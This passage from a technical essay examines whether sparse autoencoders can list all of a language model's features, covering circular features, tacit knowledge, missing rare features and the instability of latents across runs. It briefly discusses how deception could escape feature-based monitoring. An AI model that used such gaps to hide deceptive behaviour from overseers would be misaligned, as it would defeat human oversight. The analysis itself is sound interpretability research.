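Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had run together two different claims. One was that features are one-dimensional, which he was willing to give up. The other was that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which he thought mattered much more. It has two parts:

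- Composition as addition: the model represents several features at once by adding their representations together.
- Intensity as scaling: the model represents a stronger version of a feature by making its representation longer.

In the notation used earlier for the linear representation hypothesis, the revised version amounts to

$$a = \sum_i x_i\, w_i(\theta_i)$$

where $x_i$ is still the strength of feature $i$, but its direction $w_i$ can now depend on a position $\theta_i$. For days of the week, $\theta$ is the angle around the circle. An ordinary feature has only one direction, so $\theta$ drops out.

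This new definition is reasonable. Engels and colleagues accept it, and describe their circles as linear in the sense that they lie in a plane. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also allows changes in angle to be meaningful, as long as intensity scales linearly. Olah pointed out that probes and steering vectors still work under the new definition, because each point on the circle still corresponds to a direction.

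But the repair makes it harder to say what a complete list would contain. Every angle gives a direction, and Olah noted that counting each direction as a feature would produce infinitely many features. The list would instead need one entry for the whole circle, with a rule for reading the angle, and an SAE doesn't produce such entries. Engels and colleagues argue that its sparsity penalty pushes it to cover the plane with many separate latents. Each might have a sensible description, such as "Tuesday", but the list would not show that they form a circle.

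Olah suggested that continuity would be a reason to treat a shape as one feature. For example, if a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, the positions between days would have meaning. Engels and colleagues had found some evidence of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early" moved a day's position towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a weekday around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.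 Prompts that were ambiguous between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than along the arc between the days.

These results suggest that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, a list with seven entries would not miss any concept between Monday and Tuesday, but it would still leave out the order of the days. Gupta and colleagues also cite 2026 work in which a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle but did not use the circle in its calculation. I'd be cautious about extending the seven-state result to other shapes, because there are only seven days. Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

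The revised definition could also turn out to be false. Lee and colleagues list a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, that represented a token's position in concentric layers like an onion. The length of the network's activation seems to indicate position, so it can't simply indicate intensity. Olah wrote that if representations are not mathematically linear, the field would have to go "back to the drawing board". This network shows that training can produce nonlinear representations, but it is a single small network of a different design, so it doesn't show that language models have them.

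Another way to save the strong hypothesis is to weaken it slightly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states it as the claim that "all or the vast majority" of features are directions. A few circular features and onion representations would not refute that version. But the weaker version also wouldn't support a claim that a model will never do something, because the exceptions might include the features relevant to that behavior.

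### Features that make sense only inside a computation

Even if every feature were a direction, people might not understand what each one means. Smith used the term "monosemanticity assumption" for the belief that they would, and pointed out that this belief is separate from linearity and superposition.

Smith gives the example of a counter in a computer program, a number that goes up by one each time the program repeats a step. The counter has a simple job, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a feature like this, the usual method of describing a latent by the texts that activate it most strongly would fail, because those texts might have nothing in common. A researcher would need to understand the surrounding computation before describing the feature.

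Nobody has shown that language models contain many features of this kind. Smith argues that it would be surprising if they contained none, since each pass through the network would then involve only shallow steps from input to output. This seems right to me, though it doesn't show how common such features are. Concepts with no human counterpart would be harder to explain, because understanding the computation might not be enough.

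Even features with obvious descriptions present two other difficulties. It isn't clear what counts as a single concept. "Dog" might be one concept or a combination of many breeds, and a model could represent both "dog" and "greyhound". A feature's meaning may also depend on where the model uses it. Smith studied small language models on sentences where a verb has to agree with an earlier noun. In those sentences, some latents appeared to track whether the noun was singular or plural, but the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested a more specific meaning. A single description for each latent would be misleading in one setting or the other.

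A latent that nobody can interpret is almost as bad for safety by enumeration as a missing one. If researchers understood 99% of a dictionary with 34 million latents, they still could not rule out that some of the other 340,000 were dangerous.

### Why a longer list may be a worse one

Training a larger dictionary because features seem to be missing can make the list worse. In Smith's example, a model represents coloured shapes by adding a direction for the colour to a direction for the shape. There are three colours and three shapes, so the model has six features. A dictionary could list these six or all nine combinations, such as "red circle" and "green square".

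Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the one with more directions. Suppose the model's directions are at right angles, every direction in the dictionary has length 1, and the colour and the shape each have strength 1. The activation for a red circle then has length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

| Dictionary | Entries | Active for a red circle | Sparsity penalty |
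|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | $2\lambda$ |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | $1.41\lambda$ |

An SAE with room for nine entries therefore has a lower loss if it learns one entry for each combination. This longer list has no entry for "red", although the model has that feature. The SAE may also fail on new inputs. If the training data contained no green squares, it would not learn an entry for them, while the six-entry dictionary could still represent a green square.

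The gap grows quickly. With ten colours and ten shapes, the model would have 20 features and the dictionary might have 100 entries. In the extreme case, an SAE could learn one entry for every example in its training data, which would reconstruct every example without showing which features the model uses. Real SAEs are not that large, and researchers can use other training objectives, but a longer list is not always closer to the model's own list of features.

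*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) raises similar problems, although it still seeks strong guarantees. It describes SAEs as the most scalable and principled current tools for finding features. But SAEs may omit important features that are entangled with others, and the features they find may not be the smallest meaningful units and are not guaranteed to match the model's causal structure. A search can find all the directions only if there is a definite set to find. Whether the data determine a single correct list is a separate mathematical question.

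### Knowledge that no feature stands for

A model's behavior may also reflect information that none of its features represent. Smith draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it behaves as if it had the information, but no part of it stands for that information.

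Dennett argues that some knowledge must be tacit because explicit representations need something to use them. A chess player may have a mental picture of the board, but choosing a move from the picture is much the same problem as choosing one from the real board. A written rule about how knights move would need a further process to apply it. At some point there has to be a process that works without using another representation.

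Smith's main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program that uses a neural network to evaluate positions and searches through possible sequences of moves. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because a very deep search found that A leads to better positions on average. Some value in the program records the choice of A. But the reason for the choice is the result of the whole search, so there may be no feature that stands for it, and a complete list of the network's features would leave it out.

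The same could be true of goals. Many animals behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but they do it through many separate habits and don't represent the goal anywhere. A model might similarly deceive people through many small tendencies, without a "deceive the user" feature that causes it.

One could reply that tacit knowledge isn't represented, so a list of what the model represents is complete without it. That keeps the definition intact but doesn't help with safety, because the model would still behave the same way. A better reply is that researchers never planned to stop at features. Elhage and colleagues wanted to make claims about circuits, and a full account of the circuits might reveal a search or a set of habits. I think this mostly answers the chess example, but accepting it means accepting that no list of features would be enough, however long.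 It is also unclear how many real cases of tacit knowledge there are. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model and uses AlphaZero only to show that tacit knowledge is possible.

Tacit knowledge also complicates estimates of the number of missing features, such as the one based on London boroughs. A fact that the model can recite but that no latent matches shows a missing feature only if the model needs a separate direction for each fact. Lee and colleagues cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who studied two language models and found linear representations for relations between things often mentioned together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for relations between things rarely mentioned together, such as companies and their chief executives. The models may store the rarer relations in some other form, or they may not have learned them well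 enough to store them at all.

### What the weak hypothesis is enough for

Smith used SAEs at work and did not think the critique made them useless. Most applications need only some features to be directions. Someone who wants to steer a model away from sycophancy needs a direction for sycophancy, and it doesn't matter to them whether the model represents weekdays as a circle. Similarly, Olah wrote in his 2024 note that imperfect theories can still be productive.

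This is a good defence of the research, but the weak hypothesis is so easy to satisfy that it gives little support to any particular application. Lee and colleagues point out that it is very hard to falsify, because one linear feature is enough to make it true. Evidence about one feature also doesn't carry over to another feature or to a new model. Someone who monitors a model for deception relies on the more specific claim that this model represents deception as a direction at a particular layer on the inputs it will receive. Lee and colleagues propose stating the hypothesis in roughly this form, specifying the model, location, feature and dataset, so that an experiment could disprove it.

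Researchers in 2026 still hold both attitudes to completeness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes an "ambitious" orientation, in which researchers work towards complete mechanistic understanding, and a "pragmatic" one, in which they judge methods by whether they help on measurable safety tasks. The survey also lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

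The pragmatic approach does not allow conclusions about all of a model's features. A partial list can show that a model has a feature for deception, but not that it lacks one. It also cannot show that no deception feature takes part in a particular circuit, because the list may omit one that does.

A partial list of features can still help catch unexpected dangers, because a reader may come across a feature that nobody had thought to look for. But if a reader finds nothing worrying in the whole list, there could still be a danger in a feature that the search missed, an entry that the reader misunderstood, or behaviour that no single feature represents.

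## How many features current methods miss

The best-known estimate of how many features are missing comes from Olah, in the July 2024 research updates from Anthropic's interpretability team. The team asked readers to treat these updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. One of the team's SAEs had found 13 million features in Claude, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude also knew about small coffee shops there and could answer questions about which streets cross. Olah reckoned that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. That suggests Claude has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found, or at least 1.3 billion.

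The San Francisco example may not be typical of the whole model. Features for grammar or punctuation, for instance, presumably don't each have a hundred related features missing from the dictionary. But if even a tenth of the 13 million features did, the model would have about 140 million features in total, and the dictionary would be missing more than 90% of them.

Olah called the missing features "dark matter" because researchers can see signs of them in the model's behaviour but can't observe them directly. He thought they might be the vast majority of features, though each would matter less because it is rarely active. Unless someone develops much more efficient methods, features rarer than some threshold may be impossible to find.

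### Whether everything a model can recall has its own feature

The estimate assumes, though Olah did not say so explicitly, that a model has a feature for each thing it can recall. As with the London boroughs, the model might instead identify a coffee shop by combining features it uses for other things.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of New York City, which a model could specify with one feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state". Combinations of ten features, each either present or absent, can distinguish 1,024 things.

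The model would still have to connect the combination to facts about the shop, such as its address, but it may not need a separate direction in the residual stream to do so. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each equal 1 when their feature is present and 0 when it is absent. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is active only when both features are present, so it can trigger the right answer from the combination. An SAE trained on the residual stream before that neuron would have no coffee-shop feature to find.

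Larger SAEs find entries for more of the missing concepts, as they should if those concepts have their own features. But a larger SAE may also create single entries for combinations of features, as in the earlier example of coloured shapes, so a new entry for a coffee shop is only weak evidence that the model has a coffee-shop feature. A better test would be to remove that entry's direction from the activations and measure what the model gets worse at. If it got worse only at questions about that shop, that would suggest the shop has its own feature. If it also got worse at questions about the shop's neighbours, the entry would probably be a combination.

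Smaller dictionaries do seem to miss some concepts entirely, rather than just representing them more coarsely, even if the hundredfold estimate is too high. Anthropic's researchers found a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features in their two larger dictionaries, but nothing similar in the same region of the smallest one.

### Common concepts get entries first

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also reports a more systematic test of which concepts have their own latent. The researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude then described each latent, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions specifically identified the concept.

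This procedure can miss a latent that is active on an earlier token, ranks sixth or has a bad description. It can also count a latent that is broader than the concept. For example, one described as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just about have counted as a Feynman feature. The finding that about 60% of London boroughs had features could therefore be too low or too high.

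For the main test, the researchers chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They preferred concepts with an unambiguous one-word name, so that they could estimate how often each appeared in text by searching for the word. Some ambiguity remained, since "lead" is also a verb. In every category, the dictionaries usually had entries for common concepts but not for rare ones. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts.

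The useful measure of a dictionary's size turned out to be its number of live entries. Many latents in large dictionaries are "dead", which here means that they were not active at all on a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept had a 50% chance of an entry at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of live entries:

| Total entries | Dead | Live entries | Rough 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
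| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Once in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

When the researchers adjusted for the number of live entries in each dictionary, the three curves roughly overlapped. This overlap is stronger evidence for the relationship than three separate thresholds would be, but it comes from only one layer of one model.

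Some of the latents classed as "dead" in the largest dictionary may just be very rare. A latent active on one token in 12 million would have about a 43% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10 million. Most latents are probably active on several tokens when their concept comes up, which would make this less likely.

Even when a concept has an entry, the entry may not be active every time the concept appears. In the July 2024 updates, other researchers at Anthropic used Claude to pick out passages about a given concept to check how often the matching feature was active. They found some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic. Features for rarely mentioned concepts are hard to test even after an SAE has found them. The researchers could not run the check for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because 160,000 passages of 128 tokens each, about 20 million tokens in total,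 did not contain enough mentions of the bridge.

Rare features could still matter collectively. Anthropic's researchers speculate that the pattern in their coverage tests comes from Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common thing is about $1/n$ as common as the first. If there were 1.3 billion features and they followed this law, those ranked below the top 13 million would together be active about 27% as often as the top 13 million combined. Each one would be negligible, but an SAE that lacked all of them would miss something on a large share of inputs.

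### What it would take to find a rare concept

Here is an example with assumed numbers. Suppose texts mention a San Francisco neighbourhood once in a million tokens and a coffee shop once in a billion. Also suppose that:

- a concept has an even chance of an entry when the number of live entries is 1 divided by its frequency, as in the tests above;
- the SAE has to see a concept 100 times to learn it;
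- each activation has 4,000 numbers, so each entry needs 4,000 weights in the encoder and 4,000 in the decoder.

| | Neighbourhood | Coffee shop |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Live entries needed | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Weights in the SAE | 8 billion | 8 trillion |
| Training tokens | 100 million | 100 billion |

The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of entries multiplied by the amount of data. Capturing the coffee shop takes a thousand times more of each, and so a million times as much compute. If two thirds of the entries died during training, as in Anthropic's largest dictionary, the SAE would have to be about three times larger still. Even then, it would have a 50% chance of containing an entry for the coffee shop, and only at one layer.

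Anthropic's researchers also thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that finding them in every layer would take much more compute than training the model. They suggested developing SAEs that take less compute to run or learn better from few examples.

The example also suggests changing the SAE's training data. In a collection of San Francisco restaurant reviews, the coffee shop might come up once in a million tokens, and an SAE with a million live entries might then be enough. This works only if coverage depends on how often a concept appears in the SAE's training data, rather than in the model's. The coverage tests can't show this, because Anthropic trained its SAEs on text very similar to the model's training data. A concept that was rare in the SAE's data was therefore also rare in the model's, and the model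 may have represented it less clearly.

### What the reconstruction error contains

Researchers can also look for missing features in the part of the activations that an SAE fails to rebuild. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three open-weight language models and two publicly released collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. (This is Logan Smith, not the Lewis Smith who criticised the strong feature hypothesis.) They took the error $e = a - \hat{a}$ for about 247,000 activations and looked for a matrix $B$ that predicts it from the original activation:

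$$e \approx B\,a$$

They call the part that $B$ predicts linear error, and the rest nonlinear error. They fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on the others. They report that linear error makes up about half of the error vector, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. The size of the error was even easier to predict. They say a linear formula explains over 90% of its variation, with a range of 70% to 95% across their main experiments.

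Missing features might produce linear error. Suppose a model has three features whose directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are at right angles and have length 1, and an SAE has learned only the first two. The error is $x_3 w_3$. The dot product of the activation and $w_3$ is $x_3$, so a matrix can map the activation to the whole error.

But shrinkage also produces linear error, even if no feature is missing. An SAE that halved every strength would have an error of $0.5a$, which is perfectly predictable from the activation $a$. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10% too short, but that shrinkage didn't explain most of the linear error. If it did, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5. They think the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. We can't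 infer from this how many features are missing, because one strong feature that is always active could produce as much error as a million rare ones.

Nonlinear error may contain missing features too. Suppose the missing features account for 30% of the variance, are independent of the others, and point in every direction equally often. A matrix can't separate their part of an activation from the rest, so its best prediction of that part is 30% of the whole activation. This prediction explains only 30% of the variance in the error. The other 70% would count as nonlinear, even though it consists entirely of features with ordinary directions. A billion rare features packed into a few thousand dimensions would probably resemble this case more than the example with three features.

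Engels and colleagues favour a different interpretation, in which nonlinear error contains fewer features that SAEs have yet to learn. They have several pieces of evidence:

- In the middle layers, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the average number of active latents stayed the same. Linear error fell.
- A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the linear error.
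- The latents of the SAE trained on nonlinear error were about 5 percentage points less interpretable.

The first difference is the most important, because learning more features should reduce whichever kind of error contains the missing ones. However, it covers only the features that the larger dictionaries learned. Features too rare for any of the dictionaries to learn would leave the same error in all of them. The other two differences are rather small. The results show fairly clearly that the two kinds of error differ, but they don't show that nonlinear error is free of missing features.

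Losing the nonlinear error also harms the language model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either kind of error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the error added. They also found that a better way of choosing which latents to activate reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error.

Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so researchers can use a small SAE to predict where a larger one will fail. It makes sense to trust a failed search for a feature less if it relied on those tokens.

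### Curved features can use up a dictionary

The estimates so far assume that a larger dictionary contains proportionally more of the model's features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show how this could fail when the values of a feature form a curve or surface (a feature manifold), like the circle of weekdays. They trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that each added latent could cover a smaller arc and slightly reduce the loss. The improvement stopped only after dozens of latents.

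An SAE with a limited number of latents has to choose between these improvements and learning new features. Suppose a circular feature is present on 10% of inputs, and one more latent for it would reduce the loss on those inputs by 0.001. The average loss would then fall by 0.0001. A latent for a new feature might reduce the loss by 1 whenever that feature is present, but if that happens on one input in 100,000, the average loss would fall by only 0.00001. Adding another latent for the circle therefore reduces the average loss ten times as much.

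Michaud and colleagues turn this into a model with two quantities. Features become rarer down the ranking, so that the $i$th most common is present with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. With $n$ latents on one feature, the remaining loss on it is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, so a small $\beta$ means that each feature keeps rewarding extra latents for a long time. For a dictionary with $N$ latents, the number of different features it finds, $D$, grows as follows:

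$$D \propto N \ \text{ if } \alpha < \beta, \qquad D \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}} \ \text{ if } \beta < \alpha$$

In the second case, the share of latents that represent new features shrinks towards zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold (a curved feature), an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

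Michaud and colleagues say they have not resolved whether real SAEs behave like this. The strongest evidence that they don't comes from the paper's experiments with artificial manifolds. When a feature could vary in intensity as well as position, as real features seem to, the SAEs stopped benefiting from additional latents after about two per dimension. Two-dimensional features such as the weekday circle would then use about four latents each, which is a small loss.

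They also looked for crowded latents in real SAEs. If thousands of latents shared a small manifold, many would point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. Few did in the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the one they checked more closely, the neighbours were all dead. An SAE for the image classifier InceptionV1 had many more nearly parallel latents, but these might just be duplicates.

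Their estimate of $\alpha$ looks like a mistake. They ranked Gemma Scope latents by how often each was active, measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 on logarithmic axes, and concluded that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their formula the slope should be $-(1+\alpha)$, which makes $\alpha$ negative and suggests the harmless case. The slopes are weak evidence, though, because, as they warn, a latent's frequency may differ from that of any real feature.

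Anthropic's coverage tests don't distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one either. In the harmful case, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls in proportion to $N^{-(1+\beta)}$. When $\beta$ is small, this is almost the same as the $1/N$ seen in the tests. In the harmless case it falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$, which also fits if $\alpha$ is close to zero. A dictionary can therefore find rarer concepts at the expected rate while using most of its latents on a few curved features.

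This is a good reason not to use the number of latents as a count of concepts. Some latents are dead, others may split a single feature between them, and others may represent combinations of features. Olah's estimate multiplies 13 million latents by a hundred, so if 13 million overstates how many features the SAE found, his total is also too high.

### Estimates in 2026

*Scaling Monosemanticity* gave no estimate of the total number of features in 2024, and the May 2026 edition still contains none. That edition keeps the judgement that the paper's dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude too small to capture every feature, and the doubt that "all the features" is the right way to frame the problem.

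Delisle and Tan found in 2026 that massive activations barely affected the scores of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the dictionaries Engels and colleagues used, which makes some of the older findings easier to trust. But massive activations inflated the scores of the newer Qwen Scope dictionaries, so a trend in published scores would be a poor guide to whether coverage is improving.

Researchers can also measure the gap by how much worse a model's predictions become when it runs on an SAE's reconstructions. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 result from OpenAI, where researchers did this to GPT-4 using an SAE with 16 million latents. Its predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. This shows that the SAE lost information the model needed, but not how many features that information belongs to.

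None of this evidence justifies replacing Olah's "at least a hundred times" with a more precise number. Given the coverage tests, dictionaries very likely miss most rare concepts that have their own features. The number of concepts with their own features is still unclear, and estimates of it could be off by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

### Training on a narrower domain

If an SAE misses concepts because they are rare in its training data, training on text where they are common should recover some of them. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with their medical SAEs, which explained more of the variance in activations on medical text than Gemma Scope did. The latents were also more closely related to medicine, and the paper's examples include latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the inner ear. Its examples of Gemma Scope latents active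 on the same kind of text include ones for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get".

O'Neill and colleagues also repeated the analysis of linear and nonlinear error. The medical SAEs left less error, and a matrix could predict less of the remaining error. They conclude that their SAEs had learned most of the linear structure that Gemma Scope missed. That is plausible, but the calculation about features that point in every direction applies here too.

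The small amount of training data is a more direct reason to doubt that these SAEs learned every feature required for medicine. O'Neill and colleagues trained them on 49 million tokens. If an SAE needs 100 examples to learn a concept, as in the earlier example, these SAEs could learn only concepts that appear at least once in about 490,000 tokens. Many rare diseases probably appear less often than that, even in exam questions. SAEs may need fewer than 100 examples, but the largest of these had about a million latents, which leaves fewer than 50 training tokens per latent.

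Some of the improvement may also have come from the format of the data. Most of the training text was multiple-choice exam questions, which O'Neill and colleagues put into a uniform layout, partly so that the SAEs would not use many latents for structure. This format put Gemma Scope at a disadvantage that had little to do with medicine.

Even so, the results support the idea that the SAE's own data matters. The language model was the same, so it had seen each disease equally often, yet the medical SAEs had features for medical concepts that Gemma Scope seemed to lack. O'Neill and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kissane and colleagues (2024), whose SAEs learned features for refusing requests when trained on chat data but not when trained on general text. This may also apply to Claude 3 Sonnet, because Anthropic trained its dictionaries without any chat-formatted text.

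For safety work, choosing the domain is difficult. Researchers can collect medical questions because they can recognize them. But to find an unexpected kind of deception this way, they would need text in which the model often engages in it, and anyone with that text would already know a good deal about the problem.

### Latents that are active much of the time

SAEs can also have trouble with features that are nearly always present, because the sparsity penalty discourages latents for them. Trained SAEs still contain some "dense" latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on more than half. These latents are hard to describe from examples, and some researchers suspected that they were side effects of training and tried to remove them by adding penalties.

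Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the model. They removed the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the activations of a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned about as many dense latents as the original. This is good evidence that something in the activations causes SAEs to learn dense latents.

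Many dense latents came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can go above or below a midpoint. This is another reason an SAE can have more latents than there are features.

Sun and colleagues then found that some of the dense latents track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others, in the last layer, raise or lower the chance that the next token starts with a particular letter. It makes sense for a model to keep information like this available all the time, since a full stop, for example, becomes more likely as a sentence gets longer.

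One pair seems to help control how confident the model is. Its combined strength was closely related to entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Removing the pair lowered the entropy, but much less when the researchers prevented the model from rescaling its activations in response. This suggests that the model uses the pair's direction to adjust its confidence through rescaling. A search for latents that represent topics would have missed the pair, because the texts that activate it don't share an obvious subject.

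Another group of latents may have no fixed meaning. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent in a pair, then asked a language model to judge which of the two the new text matched. For the pairs that responded best to steering, the judge called only about 2 to 5% of cases unclear when it was given examples from the same text, but 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts. The latents may mark whichever idea is currently active, in which case no single description would be right. Or each may have a constant meaning too abstract for anyone to have recognised.

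Dense features could account for some of the linear error that Engels and colleagues found. They suggested giving SAEs a separate channel for a few dense directions, so that the sparse latents would not have to represent them. This seems more promising than penalising dense latents, which would push a real feature out of the dictionary just because it is common.

Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. Some of the unexplained latents may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even where the model has dense features, the latents may not match them one to one, because an SAE can reconstruct features that usually occur together from many different mixtures of them.

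## Whether there is a single correct list of features

Coverage is well defined only if there is a definite set of concepts to count. If two searches return different lists that explain the activations equally well, it is unclear what either list would need to contain to be complete.

Features are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible list, apart from the order of its entries, so that independent searches agree. The simplest failure is two features that always occur together. Suppose every text that mentions a certain song also mentions its singer, and vice versa, and the model gives both features the same strength $x$. Then

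$$a = x\,w_1 + x\,w_2 = x\,(w_1 + w_2)$$

Every such activation points along $w_1 + w_2$. A dictionary with a single entry in that direction reconstructs them perfectly, and so does one with two entries that add up to the same vector. More text of the same kind won't help distinguish these dictionaries, but a text that mentions only the singer would, because its activation would point along $w_2$. An experiment on the model might also help, if some later layer responds to $w_1$ but not to $w_2$.

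Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, pose the problem more generally by treating concepts as hidden causes of the activations and asking whether two different sets of causes could produce exactly the same data. In their smallest example, the activation takes only two values, $u$ and $v$, each half the time. On the first account, concepts $c$ and $d$ are equally common, $c$ always produces $u$, and $d$ always produces $v$. On the second, concept $a$ occurs three quarters of the time and produces $u$ in two thirds of those cases and $v$ in the rest, while concept $b$ occurs the remaining quarter of the time and always produces $v$. Both accounts fit the data perfectly, but when the activation is $v$, the concept is certainly $d$ on the first account and equally likely to be $a$ or $b$ on the second.

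### Different starting points give different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the random weights an SAE starts from affect which latents it learns. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the same MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair the latents of one SAE with those of the other, maximizing the pairs' overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

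Only 42% of the latents were shared, and for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were. Some of the unmatched latents had good descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so not all of them were meaningless.

Perhaps there is a long fixed list of features and each SAE finds part of it by chance. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in each SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). So some latents must reappear reliably while others hardly ever do.

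Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual SAE latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents. For each latent in a given SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The unstable share fell at first with more training, but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

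The unstable latents were active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The disagreement is therefore less worrying for explaining typical behaviour, but it remains a concern when searching for something rare.

Both studies use a lenient standard for a match. If two features are at right angles, a latent that mixes them equally has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with each, so it would count as a match for either. The true rate of agreement on individual features could therefore be lower than these figures. Shared settings can also inflate agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed.

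### Whether the disagreement is only about how to divide a space

Two SAEs can disagree about individual latents while capturing the same information, just as two different sets of arrows can span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this. The unstable latents of one SAE occupied a smaller part of activation space than the stable ones, and that part was largely the same from run to run.

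They also built artificial data to check that the explanation could work. It had 100 features in 32 dimensions: 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, even though the data contained a definite list of 20.

This shows that such crowding is enough to make latents unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues say it doesn't prove that crowding causes all the instability in real models. By their measure, the unstable latents in real models spread over about 60% of the available dimensions rather than a plane, so knowing that they share a subspace doesn't narrow down their directions very much. Massive activations separately cause part of the disagreement between SAEs, by making them differ in which latents matter most.

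The type of SAE also makes a large difference:

| SAE on GPT-2 | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK (keeps the $K$ largest) | 32 | 0.86 | 5% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 10% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 12% | 50% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each latent) | 58 | 0.88 | 3% | 62% |

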